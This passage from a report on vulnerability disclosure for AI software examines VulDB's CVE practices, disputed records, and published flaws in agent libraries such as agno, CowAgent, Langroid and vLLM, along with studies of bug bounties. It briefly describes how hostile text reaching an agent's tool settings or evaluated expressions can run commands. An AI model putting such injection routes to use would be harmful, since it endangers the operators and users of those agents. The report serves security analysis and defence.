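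VulDB prefers a private channel, such as email. If that isn't possible, it recommends "semi-public" channels, including a forum post, an issue on the project's page and GitHub's form for reporting vulnerabilities. GitHub's form is private, but anyone can read an issue on a public project. VulDB considers itself obliged to process a flaw once its details are public, whether or not the maintainer is involved. If the student opened an issue about Pelmet's calculator, she would have followed VulDB's advice and also published the flaw, perhaps before either volunteer had read her message.

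Submitters may reserve a CVE number before publication so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. VulDB's *Embargo Policy* allows a longer period of secrecy by agreement, for example while the maintainer prepares a fix.

### Points, rank and credit

VulDB gives registered users points, which determine their rank on the site, but pays no bounty for flaws in other people's products. VulDB's *Points* lists 3 to 20 points for a new vulnerability (depending on the detail supplied), 1 to 3 for a change to an existing entry, and 5 for a comment. Submitters can also be named in the CVE record, which may help a student looking for a first job in security.

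According to VulDB's *Weak Submission*, these rewards lead many users to submit old findings or look through code repositories for something to report. VulDB welcomes this and does not reject a flaw just because the product is obscure or the attack is simple. It argues that a CNA should not be a gatekeeper and that the users of the data should filter it themselves. The CVE rules partly support this view, since they advise a CNA that can't reach a clear decision to assign a number. Flaws in small agent libraries can therefore get a public record even if no large company uses the software.

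VulDB gives more points for thorough write-ups, but no extra points for waiting until a fix is ready. A user who agrees a 60-day embargo with a maintainer apparently earns the same number of points as one who submits the same details at once. VulDB does discourage careless reports. It may give low priority to users whose submissions are repeatedly merged or rejected, limit how much they can submit or, in cases of abuse, ban them.

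### Disputing a record

Anyone who disagrees with a CVE record may dispute it. The dispute starts with the responsible CNA and can then go to its Root, a top-level Root and finally a council of Roots. The CVE Program (2022) set out this sequence in its first dispute policy. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a revised policy took effect on 2 July 2025.

To contest a VulDB entry, a maintainer has to identify it, state what is wrong and give a reason with evidence. If VulDB finds the objection reasonable, it marks the entry as disputed and adds the maintainer's argument, as VulDB's *Dispute* explains. It withdraws an entry only if the entire entry is wrong. The CVE rules recommend that CNAs agree with a maintainer who says a flaw exists, but make no such recommendation when a maintainer says it does not.

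Such cases can be hard to settle. In October 2025, the security researcher known as Solar Designer disputed CVE numbers that VulDB had issued for faults in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. A malicious configuration file could trigger the faults, but Solar Designer (2025) objected in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* that such files are probably trusted input, so an attacker who can change them may gain nothing new. VulDB replied that a web page might let someone with limited rights edit the settings, and that people sometimes download configuration files from untrusted places. Solar Designer later conceded that a CNA would struggle to judge the case without the maintainers' input, and that the earlier criticism might have been too harsh. The same question applies to reports about agents designed to run code.

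A member of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, advised the critics to file disputes and suggested that a CNA with many disputes might warrant some sort of action. But a dispute doesn't always produce a decision. According to its minutes, the Board has discussed records that remain disputed permanently. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to leave both views on the record for users to weigh.

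According to MITRE, disputes arise more often after a record is published than before, sometimes because the maintainer had no security process or because messages were lost. By then, scanners may have copied the record. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* lists ten databases that its maintainers had to contact separately in July and August 2026 about withdrawn records. Five still presented all nine of Open WebUI's withdrawn CVE numbers as findings, and others showed the rejection but kept the severity scores.

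### How long other publishers wait

Other organisations that publish flaws in software they don't own usually commit to a waiting period. The Zero Day Initiative gives a maintainer 120 days to fix a flaw. If there is no fix by then, it can publish a limited advisory so that users can protect themselves. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also sets 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It grants no extensions and cuts the period to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. According to its *Report a Vulnerability*, VulnCheck contacts the maintainer on the finder's behalf, so a student like Pelmet's doesn't have to negotiate.

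CERT/CC plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the maintainer, or on another date negotiated with the reporter. Under *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC sends a reminder before publication to a maintainer who has not replied, and it tries to warn the makers of products that depend on the software.

GitHub's private reporting works differently because GitHub supplies only the channel. If a project has turned the feature on, a finder can send a report through a form on the project's page, and the maintainers handle it in GitHub Security Advisories. GitHub sets no deadline, and the maintainers decide when to publish the advisory, but a finder who doesn't want to wait can take the report elsewhere.

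| Route | Who contacts the maintainer | Time before publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | The submitter, and VulDB by email when possible | No stated minimum; a decision usually takes 2 to 7 business days | Longer embargo by agreement |
| Zero Day Initiative | The Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Limited advisory if there is no fix |
| VulnCheck | VulnCheck, by email only | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
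| CERT/CC | CERT/CC | 45 days from the first attempt at contact | Another date negotiated with the reporter |
| GitHub private reporting | The finder, through a private form | No deadline | None set by GitHub |

### AI companies without a reporting channel

All these routes work better if the software's maker has said where to send reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for such a channel at 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, the standard file in which websites name a security contact, and the companies' own sites. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36%), though about a quarter of those had a public statement on security.

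Another 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, about 16% had a formal programme without payment, and 21 companies offered little more than an address. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

A company with a reporting channel may still not accept reports about AI. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those that did usually accepted reports of unauthorised data access and often excluded jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its restrictions). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the later conference version by Piao, Li and Woods, has the same main percentages.

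The sample covers only companies whose products Gartner listed, so it can't show how many volunteer projects lack a reporting channel. Small libraries have fewer people to write a policy, which suggests that a larger share of them lack one, but many can turn on GitHub's reporting form in a few minutes. Governments are pressing companies to set up channels. In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises suppliers to publish a disclosure policy and define how they will assess reports, fix flaws and obtain CVE numbers.

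### The EU's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required some software makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

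The duty depends on evidence of an attack, so the student's private report about Pelmet would not trigger it. Notifications go to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They don't replace a CVE record or give the public a new source of warnings.

The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity. Pelmet's volunteers would therefore have no duty to report, but a company that sold a product containing Pelmet would have to report an exploited flaw in that product. A company that gives away an agent library but earns money from it may also count as a manufacturer.

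The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, and they are exempt from the Act's fines. The article that creates these duties applies from December 2027, more than a year after the manufacturers' deadline.

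### Should VulDB wait for an answer?

VulDB's argument for publishing without a vendor's reply is strongest when a flaw is already public. Attackers can read the same blog post or bug report as VulDB's moderators, and users need a record before their scanners can warn them. If VulDB had to wait for a reply, any vendor could block a record by ignoring its email. VulDB also reports that more than 90% of its notices get no response, so it thinks waiting mostly helps attackers. In the messages that Solar Designer reposted, VulDB said that cooperation had increased drastically after it started naming unresponsive vendors in its records, but it gave no figures.

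Guidance from GCVE, an alternative system for numbering vulnerabilities, partly supports this position. Under that guidance, disclosure may have to come before a fix when attacks have begun or users need to protect themselves.

The argument is much weaker for flaws that are still secret, and VulDB has said that most of the submissions in its queue were not public anywhere else. Attackers may learn of these flaws from VulDB's own entry. The 72-hour rule doesn't apply to them, even on VulDB's reading, and VulDB's policies set no minimum time for the maintainer to prepare a fix.

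Volunteers are also harder to reach by email. A company can staff a security address, but a small project may have only a page on GitHub. VulDB explains that it handles hundreds of vulnerabilities a day, unpaid, and can't follow every project's preferred procedure. Suppose Pelmet's maintainers had turned on GitHub's private reporting form but listed no email address. If the student submitted the calculator flaw to VulDB on a Monday without telling them, VulDB would not use the form. The flaw could be public by Wednesday, and the maintainers might first hear of it from a worried user.

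The low response rate can't show that maintainers don't care about security. Some may have ignored the warning, but others may have lost it to a spam filter or would have answered after a week's holiday.

VulnCheck also communicates only by email, so that restriction alone does not explain the disadvantage. A maintainer who misses VulnCheck's first message has about four months to notice a later one. For flaws that are not yet public, VulDB could wait a fixed period and then publish even if the maintainer never answered, as CERT/CC does after 45 days. The delay would put downstream users at greater risk whenever an attacker had already found the flaw.

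## What VulDB's entries on AI tools contain, and how far to trust them

VulDB bases an entry on a finder's report and adds its own wording, scores and dates. If VulDB assigns the CVE number, most of this goes into the CVE record. Readers can compare an entry with the published submission and the project's pages.

### Command injection in agno

agno is an open-source agent library that can connect a model to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. One way to connect a tool is to start a helper program on the same computer, and a setting called "command" tells agno which program to start. In July 2025, a VulDB user reported that agno runs whatever this setting contains. According to bayuncao (2025), in *agno-agi agno v1.7.5 OS Command Injection*, an attacker whose text reaches the setting can run any command with the agent's privileges.

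VulDB received the submission on 22 July and accepted it on 6 August. Five minutes later it created the public entry, *agno-agi agno up to 1.7.5*. VulDB lists a public exploit and no known remedy, and suggests replacing agno with another product. It also says someone told the vendor about the flaw early on, but the vendor "did not respond in any way".

VulDB classes the attack as remote and easy, but its entry leaves out a condition in bayuncao's report that the flaw is dangerous only if a user's text reaches the setting. The setting exists to start the helper program, which developers would normally choose themselves. If an application let strangers fill in the setting, its developers might be more at fault than agno's. Operators would have to check how their own application fills in the setting to tell whether the entry matters to them.

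### Missing authentication in CowAgent

CowAgent is an open-source agent that people use through messaging services such as WeChat. Its agent mode, on by default since version 2.0.0, lets the model run shell commands and read and write files. York Shen found that the web console for controlling the agent had no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could give the agent instructions. In *zhayujie chatgpt-on-wechat (CowAgent) 2.0.4 Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution*, Shen (2026) accepted that running commands is the agent's purpose and identified the missing login as the flaw. The case is stronger than agno's because the default settings alone can expose an installation.

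The CVE record, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, is less useful than Shen's report. VulDB changed the title from remote code execution to missing authentication. It also attributed the flaw to "an unknown function" of the agent mode, although Shen had named the console and the address that accepts messages. Operators who read only the record would learn that some part of the agent mode lacked a login, but not that they could protect themselves by blocking outside access to the console.

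### Records that mention a fix

Langroid, another agent library, has a tool that answers questions about tables by evaluating expressions, much like Pelmet's calculator. Hostile text could insert harmful code into such an expression. GitHub assigned the CVE number for this flaw, so VulDB's entry, *Langroid up to 0.53.14 eval code injection*, mostly compiles information from elsewhere. It links to the project's advisory, lists 0.53.15 as the corrected version and identifies the code change that fixed the flaw.

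The travel company's engineer could act on this entry immediately, but VulDB claims more for the upgrade than the maintainers did. It states that upgrading eliminates the vulnerability, while the official CVE summary describes a new version that blocks the most common attacks and adds warnings to the documentation.

A flaw that lets outsiders disrupt the model server vLLM falls between these cases. When VulDB published the record on 26 May 2026, someone had proposed a fix, but the maintainers had not yet accepted it. *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* (2026), a page by Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, shows that by late November Red Hat had marked six product entries as fixed and 25 as affected. VulDB's text still described the proposed fix as awaiting acceptance.

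| Record | Finder | Channel | Report | Publication of the record | Public exploit | Recorded fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agno, CVE-2025-8665 | bayuncao | VulDB, which reports contacting the vendor | 22 July 2025, to VulDB | 6 August 2025 | Yes | None |
| CowAgent, CVE-2026-6129 | York Shen | Public GitHub issue and VulDB | 2 April 2026 | 12 April 2026 | Yes, in the issue | None |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-9540 | Zyz3366 | Public GitHub issue and VulDB | By 26 May 2026 | 26 May 2026 | Yes, in the issue | Proposed change |
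| Langroid, CVE-2025-46724 | Not named by VulDB | GitHub Security Advisories | By 28 April 2025 | 20 May 2025 | None known | Version 0.53.15 |

Of the four records, only Langroid's has a released fix, and it is also the only one that went through the maintainers' own advisory. Maintainers publish GitHub advisories themselves, so records based on those advisories mostly cover projects whose maintainers were already dealing with the flaw. The pattern therefore does not prove that VulDB's procedure prevents fixes.

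### A public issue leaves no embargo

VulDB wrote that the CowAgent project learned of the flaw "early through an issue report". That report was an issue on CowAgent's public GitHub page, so anyone could read it as soon as the maintainers could. VulDB's record links to the issue and tags it as an exploit because it contains the full method of attack.

Neither the record nor the issue mentions an earlier private warning. The vendor notification field in a copy of the issue's text, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution*, reads "Not yet notified". The copy dates the finder's test to 2 April, the day Shen submitted the flaw to VulDB. So there was no embargo, and the notice was early only in that it came ten days before the CVE record.

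The record's timeline gives 12 April as the date of disclosure, so anyone who used it to calculate the window of exposure would start counting ten days late. The agno record may have the same fault, since bayuncao's submission cited a GitHub page that could already have been public on 22 July.

A public report can still lead to a quick fix. *CVE-2026-5998*, a page by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers another CowAgent flaw reported in a public issue, whose number is seven lower than Shen's. According to the page, the vendor "responded in a very professional manner" and quickly released version 2.0.5. A later CowAgent record in GCVE's database also links to a patch. The remark that the project "has not responded yet" therefore describes one issue after ten days, and VulDB had not revised it by the end of September.

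### What the standard phrases mean

VulDB describes most flaws in stock sentences. They are usually accurate in a narrow sense, but readers can easily take them to mean more.

| Wording | What it tells the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor "did not respond in any way" | VulDB received no reply that it recognised | When VulDB wrote, to which address, and whether anyone read the message |
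| "informed of the problem early through an issue report" | Someone opened an issue on the project's page | Whether the maintainers had any private warning |
| The exploit "might be used" | A proof of concept is online | Whether anyone has attacked a real system |
| The fix "awaits acceptance" | Someone had proposed a change when VulDB wrote the text | Whether users can now install it |
| "up to 1.7.5" | The finder reported the flaw in version 1.7.5 | Whether later versions are safe |

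The last phrase can mislead people and cause scanners to miss a flaw. Suppose the student tests Pelmet 3.1, and VulDB lists the calculator flaw as affecting versions up to 3.1. If the volunteers then release 3.2, which changes the logo but leaves the flaw in place, the travel company's alert will disappear when it upgrades. The agno and CowAgent records both list the version the finder tested as the last one affected, and neither names a fixed version.

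VulDB told Solar Designer that it introduced the statement about unresponsive vendors to pressure vendors to take reports seriously. On its disclosure page, VulDB also says it may document a lack of response to warn customers about vendors that might neglect security. A flaw description that includes the statement is therefore also a judgement on the software's maintainers, and databases around the world copy it.

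VulDB keeps a private log of its attempts to contact vendors, which it can produce in a dispute. VulDB could make the phrase much more informative by publishing the date of the message and the type of address it used.

### Severity labels and scores

VulDB calls the agno flaw "critical" but gives it a base score of 6.3. On the usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores run from 0 to 10, 6.3 is "medium", and "critical" starts at 9.0. VulDB also calls Langroid's flaw "critical", with a score of 7.3. Readers should therefore rely on the score rather than the label.

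VulDB's severity scores are also open to argument. GitHub scored Langroid's flaw at 9.8, and Shen's report gave the CowAgent flaw the same score, but VulDB gave both 7.3. Shen and VulDB agreed that the CowAgent attack is easy and needs no password, but Shen rated the possible damage as high and VulDB rated it as low. Shen's rating is easier to defend, because a stranger who controls an agent with a shell can do almost anything the agent's account permits.

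Scores can also change without new evidence about the flaw, so a change doesn't mean that anyone has examined the software again. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-8665* (2025), a page on a site that collects vulnerability data, shows that agno's score under CVSS version 4.0 fell from 5.3 to 2.1 in April 2026. The lower score reflects the fact that only a proof of concept is known. Without that information, a version 4.0 score is calculated for the worst case, in which attacks are already happening. CowAgent's score fell from 6.9 to 5.5 in the same way.

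Often nobody corrects VulDB's assessment for a small project. The NVD lists the CowAgent and vLLM records as "deferred", which means its analysts have no immediate plans to work on them.

### An entry that outsiders cannot check

In March 2026, VulDB published a record for a product called LLM-Claw. According to GCVE (2026), the record describes a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and VulDB scored the flaw 8.8. The record lists no vendor and no outside finder. Its only references are two VulDB pages, one of which requires special access. VulDB recommends applying a patch but does not say where to find one.

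The flaw may be real, but the record has too little detail to confirm it or even to identify the software with confidence. Eight hours after publication, CISA added an assessment that rated the potential technical impact as "total". Such an assessment does not mean that CISA reproduced the flaw. CISA classified the CowAgent flaw as having no known attacks and no public proof of concept, although VulDB had linked to a proof of concept three days earlier.

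VulDB has given different accounts of how much proof it requires. In a post of 29 June 2026, it wrote that every accepted vulnerability must come with a working proof of concept or exploit. Its submission policy, updated eight weeks earlier, describes exploit code only as highly appreciated. On an older page, VulDB calls the CVE Program "claim-based only" and says its own moderators go further by reviewing exploits and patches when they are available. It adds there that it has used an in-house analysis tool since December 2022, but that people make the decisions. The older page fits the LLM-Claw record better than the June post does.

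### The dispute over dnsmasq and Bison

The longest public argument about VulDB's judgement concerned ordinary networking software. On 27 October 2025, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, started the thread on the oss-security mailing list that Solar Designer later joined. He quoted three new VulDB records for dnsmasq, which provides network addresses and name lookups. In all three, the attacker first had to replace the program's configuration file with a malicious one. Coopersmith argued that anyone who can do that has no need to crash the program, because they can change its settings.

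The records had other weaknesses. Andree (2025) pointed out in *New dnsmasq CVEs assigned*, on the dnsmasq mailing list, that they covered versions up to a release candidate more than ten years old. In the same exchange, Petr Menšík questioned a severity score of 7.8 for an attack that might need full administrator rights, and added that if another program passed untrusted text into dnsmasq's configuration, that program should get the CVE record.

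VulDB cited restricted web pages and downloaded configuration files. It also argued that other programs may rely on dnsmasq's exit codes, so even a simple crash could disrupt a security task. VulDB asked why developers would fix flaws triggered by a bad Word document if they could dismiss every flaw triggered by a bad configuration file.

Solar Designer had argued that the question was whether dnsmasq itself was at fault. An administrator can destroy a system with the standard command for deleting files, Solar Designer pointed out, but nobody issues a CVE number for it. In its reply, VulDB agreed about the deletion command but maintained that dnsmasq was not behaving as its developers intended.

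The comparison with Word is weak because people routinely open documents from strangers, so a word processor has to handle them safely. VulDB's example of a restricted web page is more persuasive, and Hank Leininger, writing in the same thread as Solar Designer, agreed that flaws in configuration parsers are not necessarily bogus. But VulDB did not name a real product where a user with limited rights could carry out the attack.

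VulDB withdrew the dnsmasq records that critics had challenged. Art Manion, a member of the CVE Board, had asked it to mark them as disputed instead. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12198* (2025) includes the official explanation, which cites MITRE's analysis and describes the behaviour as expected and intentional. By the same reasoning, agno's maintainers could argue that a setting for starting programs is working as intended when it starts them.

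The argument over GNU Bison, a tool that generates code for reading structured text, was about whether the reported flaws existed. VulDB had issued two records, but someone who tested Bison 3.8.2 could not reproduce either flaw. VulDB had already marked both records as disputed and noted the failed test in their descriptions. Solar Designer suspected that the faulty code might not be in Bison and thought the records should probably be withdrawn after another check.

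INCIBE's page still shows the old score of 8.5 for the dnsmasq flaw, just as old scores remain for Open WebUI's withdrawn records. Open WebUI's *AI summaries of rejected CVEs* describes a database page with a "rejected" badge above an AI-written summary of how attackers can exploit the flaw. Some such summaries advise users to install a corrected version that does not exist.

### What silence from a maintainer can mean

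VulDB had also issued four records for Kamailio, an open-source server for internet telephone calls. Olle Johansson of the Kamailio project wrote in the same thread as Solar Designer that the team had only just learned of the records from the mailing list. The team then searched its security mailbox and found VulDB's message, which a core developer had dismissed as "clearly spam".

The developer had reasons for this. The message was vague, did not name Kamailio, came from a server outside VulDB's domain, and contained links that might have led to malware. Even after the team knew the message was genuine, it could not download the configuration files that supposedly triggered the flaws. Johansson later replied in Solar Designer's thread that the site hosting the details gave an error in a language he did not understand, and asked how any open-source developer could know which reports to trust.

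Kamailio's maintainers therefore did not respond because of ordinary caution about email. VulDB could truthfully record a lack of response, but a user who read that would probably assume that the maintainers had ignored a clear warning. In a message that Solar Designer reposted, VulDB wrote that its moderation team curates these notices and that AI does not generate them, but this does not make the notices easier to recognise as genuine.

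In October 2025, VulDB said that more than 99% of its reports to vendors had gone unanswered for several years. Its policy page of March 2026 gives the share as more than 90%. Both figures can be true, but the first means that fewer than one report in a hundred got a reply, and the second allows for almost one in ten.

The lower figure could reflect the recent improvement in cooperation that VulDB described to Solar Designer, or VulDB may have rounded more cautiously. VulDB has not published the number of messages, the period the newer figure covers or its definition of a response.

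VulDB may stop contacting a vendor that repeatedly fails to reply over a long period. A project whose spam filter caught the early messages might then receive no notice of later flaws.

### VulDB's error rate

In the statement that Solar Designer reposted, VulDB also said that its moderators had rejected 16.5% of submissions over the preceding months as invalid and marked another 14.7% as duplicates. It said it had published 5,099 CVE records so far that year and withdrawn nine, just under 0.2%, because they were technically wrong.

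The rejections show that the moderators do filter reports, which spares maintainers some work because VulDB rejects most of these submissions without contacting the vendor. Duplicates are unsurprising when reports are public or several people search the same code. In OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, the page *CVE-2026-6126* links one CowAgent flaw to two VulDB submissions. In September 2026, VulDB also attributed part of the flow of submissions to universities in China and India, where students may need a CVE number to graduate and so put quantity before depth.

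Nine is a minimum, because VulDB withdraws a record only after someone has shown that it is wrong. That usually requires a maintainer to notice the record and take the time to object. For example, GCVE (2026) lists a January 2026 record that VulDB withdrew four weeks later, after the vendor objected that the flaw affected another company's product and the finder could not prove the claim.

Even if VulDB's moderators are quite careful, its records could contain many more errors than the number it has withdrawn. If the moderators caught nine out of ten invalid submissions, the ones they missed would make up about 1.8% of all submissions and about 2.7% of those accepted. Among 5,099 records, that would be roughly 136 wrong ones, or 15 times the number VulDB had withdrawn. The moderators' true success rate is unknown.

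Within a week of VulDB publishing its count of nine withdrawals, the three dnsmasq withdrawals raised the total to at least twelve. Experienced developers had publicly examined the dnsmasq records, and few agent libraries attract that kind of attention.

VulDB compared its result with a rejection rate of 14% for all CNAs in the third quarter of 2025, but did not define that rate. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. In the CVE list, "rejected" covers any number that a CNA has cancelled, including duplicates and numbers it reserved but never used. If a CNA reserved 100 numbers, published 86 correct records and cancelled the rest, it would have a rejection rate of 14% and no errors. VulDB's nine cases were published records with technical mistakes. A fair comparison would count only such records for every CNA.

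Some false claims appear in neither figure. Replying to Solar Designer, Douglas Bagnall described a bogus report about Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. The finder had obtained a CVE number from MITRE for the claimed flaw. The number stayed reserved and no record appeared, but the developers spent hours confirming that the report was false.

VulDB's error rate also covers only the submissions it chose to process. More than 200,000 were waiting in October 2025, yet in April 2026 VulDB took ten days to decide on CowAgent's flaw, so it cannot have been working in order of arrival. The submission numbers for agno and CowAgent are about 175,000 apart. If VulDB numbers submissions in sequence, it received an average of nearly 700 a day between the two. It published about 17 CVE records a day in 2025 and, by CIRCL's count, about 22 a day in the six months to late November 2026.

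Researchers could measure the error rate by trying to reproduce the flaws in a random sample of VulDB records. If they checked 300 records and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of VulDB's records were wrong. For records like agno's, they would first have to agree on who should keep strangers' text out of the setting, the maintainers or the application's developers.

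## What bug bounty data and maintainers' accounts show

VulDB rewards finders with points and leaves them to handle most of the contact with maintainers. Huntr paid finders money, gave them a private place to talk with maintainers, and published the reports afterwards. Its public pages list thousands of cases with dates, and researchers have also questioned the maintainers who had to respond to the reports.

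### How huntr handled a report

Huntr began in 2020 as a bounty platform for any project on GitHub and grew into the world's fifth-largest CNA. Protect AI, a company that sells security products for AI systems, bought it in August 2023. After 30 November that year, Huntr offered new bounties only for listed AI projects. In its notice of the change, Huntr said it might pay up to ten times more for a flaw that let an attacker read or alter a model or its training data.

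If Pelmet had been on the list, the student's report would have gone through these steps, according to Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*:

1. The student fills in a form and supplies a proof of concept and the exact way she set Pelmet up. Only she, the maintainers and huntr's staff can see the report.
2. Huntr invites the maintainers to accept or reject it. If they don't respond, the staff decide within 45 days.
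3. If the report is valid, huntr pays the student and, where appropriate, assigns a CVE number.
4. Huntr pays a separate bounty for the fix. It normally goes to the maintainers, but the student may write the fix herself.
5. The report and any CVE record enter the queue for publication 90 days after she submitted the form. The maintainers can ask for a reasonable extension.

Publication did not depend on a fix, so a maintainer could not keep a valid report secret by ignoring it. Huntr usually respected a maintainer's wish not to have a CVE number, but its staff could overrule the maintainer if the flaw put many users at serious risk.

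The guidelines were stricter than VulDB's about what counts as a vulnerability. If the maintainer took no part, staff marked reports without a clear real-world effect as "informative" instead of valid. They usually did the same with command injection in a library installed on the user's own computer, unless developers commonly used that library in applications open to the network. The agno flaw that VulDB labelled "critical" would have had to pass that test.

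### What the reports contain

Ayala and Garcia (2025) analysed 6,427 reports from huntr's public pages in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, a conference poster with preliminary results. For AI software, they took up to 100 of the latest reports on each project in huntr's list of disclosures between September 2023 and February 2025. They compared these with reports on other software, from projects with disclosures between September 2021 and September 2023.

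Path traversal was the most common flaw in the AI projects, at 11.3%, followed by improper access control at 7.6%, denial of service at 5.9% and command injection at 5.5%. The academic audits tend to miss the top two types.

About 72% of the AI flaws were rated high (48.6%) or critical (23.6%) in severity. The share was 43% among the 4,033 bounty reports in an earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025), which mostly covered other kinds of software. AI tools may be more dangerous, since many can run commands. But huntr also offered more money for flaws that could damage models and filtered out reports with little practical effect, so finders had good reason to focus on serious flaws.

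Severity ratings are partly negotiated. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that on huntr, the finder and the maintainer agreed on a severity score, and that finders' rewards typically grow with severity. The two published ratings differed for three of the four reports the paper examines in depth.

### Why half of the AI flaws appear unfixed

Ayala and Garcia found that 50.5% of the AI flaws had a fix, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in other software. They attribute the difference to the complexity of fixing AI software. A change in huntr's publication rules could have produced a similar difference.

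Before Protect AI took over huntr, outsiders could not see a report until the maintainers had provided a fix, according to Ayala, Tung and Garcia. This almost guaranteed a fix rate close to 100% among public reports. When Protect AI took over, huntr announced that it wanted to be able to publish reports even when maintainers were unresponsive or uncooperative. Its later guidelines queued reports for publication at 90 days.

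Suppose finders report 100 flaws in 2022 and another 100 in 2024, and maintainers fix half each time. If huntr publishes only the fixed flaws from 2022 but all the flaws from 2024, its pages will show a fix rate of 100% for 2022 and 50% for 2024. A researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that maintainers fixed a smaller share of flaws in 2024.

The poster also doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether a flaw had been fixed. If they relied on huntr's pages, they would have counted a flaw as unfixed whenever a maintainer fixed it without telling huntr.

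The review times suggest the same change of rules. Ayala and Garcia report that AI flaws took an average of 85.7 days to review, and conclude that maintainers resolve them more slowly than other flaws. The table compares their figures with those for earlier bounty reports, some from the platform HackerOne, that received CVE numbers.

| Time from report to end of review | AI projects | Earlier reports, mostly other software |
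|---|---|---|
| Up to a day | 1.3% | 16.2% |
| A day to two weeks | 0.9% | 33.2% |
| Two weeks to a month | 1.1% | 14.9% |
| One to three months | 81.5% | 20.5% |
| More than three months | 15.4% | 15.2% |

Nearly the same share of reviews took more than three months in both groups, but the AI group had almost no quick reviews, and most of its reports ended between one and three months. The researchers collected two dates for each report, submission and disclosure. "Review time" in the AI group may therefore mostly measure how long a report waited for the 90-day deadline, and a report could still appear in the fourth row even if the maintainer fixed the flaw in two days.

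Some of the gap in fix rates may still be real, but measuring it would require all the reports from a single period, including the private ones. The 50.5% figure is more informative on its own than in the comparison, because it suggests that much of what huntr published about AI tools consisted of zero-day advisories.

### CVE numbers that never reached the NVD

Of the AI flaws with a CVE number, 44.4% were missing from the NVD. Ayala and Garcia attribute this partly to NIST's processing problems in 2024 and the growing number of vulnerabilities. However, a delay in analysis doesn't keep a new record out of the NVD. If a CVE number is missing altogether, the CNA that assigned it may never have published the record.

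In the earlier study, Ayala, Tung and Garcia asked MITRE about 47 CVE numbers that they could not find in the NVD. MITRE attributed 27 of them to CNAs, such as bounty platforms, that had not yet published the records. Only about 1.5% of the CVE numbers from bounty reports were missing at that time, so the problem had become much worse by 2025. A backlog at huntr, which was the CNA for flaws reported through its platform, is a plausible explanation, but the poster did not test it.

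A missing record can leave users unprotected for years. One of the 47 was for a critical flaw in dompdf, a library that makes PDF files. The flaw's details had been public since October 2021, but two years later the CVE entry still listed the number as reserved. GitHub takes most of its advisories from the NVD, so it had no advisory for this flaw and sent no alerts. Of the 100 most popular projects that used dompdf, 61 still supported vulnerable versions.

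### What maintainers said about bounty reports

Huntr's data can't show how much of a burden a report is to the person who reads it. In early 2024, for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked 51 maintainers who had used huntr to list the benefits and difficulties of reviewing reports. They then had 90 maintainers rate each item and interviewed 17 at length.

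Each difficulty has a weight calculated from the ratings, and the weights add up to 1. The chance that a maintainer considers one difficulty worse than another is the first difficulty's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. For example, a focus on money or CVE numbers has a weight of 0.141 and duplicate reports have a weight of 0.043, so about 77% of maintainers would be expected to find the first more troublesome.

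| Difficulty | Listed by (of 51) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finders care about money or CVE numbers, not security | 12 | 0.141 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 12 | 0.113 |
| Difficulty testing a fix | 5 | 0.112 |
| Overstated severity | 9 | 0.096 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 22 | 0.094 |
| Time needed for review | 10 | 0.066 |
| Duplicate reports | 6 | 0.043 |

Maintainers mentioned spam most often but rated it less serious than finders' motives and the pressure to answer. Two interviewees had felt threatened, and one of them wondered whether a finder who got no immediate reply might publish the flaw or even exploit it. Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that exaggerated the severity, and seven mentioned attacks that required administrator rights, much like those in the disputed dnsmasq records.

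The maintainers still valued the process and rated private disclosure as its greatest benefit. Of the 17 interviewees, 16 wanted finders to use a private channel, and all 17 were interested in making time for genuine reports. Some said finders had uncovered flaws up to ten years old.

Of the 51 maintainers in the first survey, 38 had no background in security and 29 had no sponsorship or public funding for their project. Most of the interviewees did not understand the CVE process, even after handling reports through a platform that assigned CVE numbers. One interviewee described a flaw so hard to fix that the project removed part of the affected feature.

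In a separate survey by Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 94% of the 49 maintainers said they had spent longer on flaws with CVE numbers than on others. The most common reasons they gave were the greater complexity of these flaws, the formal process and the public scrutiny.

The Huntr users in these surveys had all accepted at least one valid report, so they probably had a better opinion of bounties than maintainers who had received only bad reports. The surveys also took place before AI-written reports became common.

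### Apache turns huntr away

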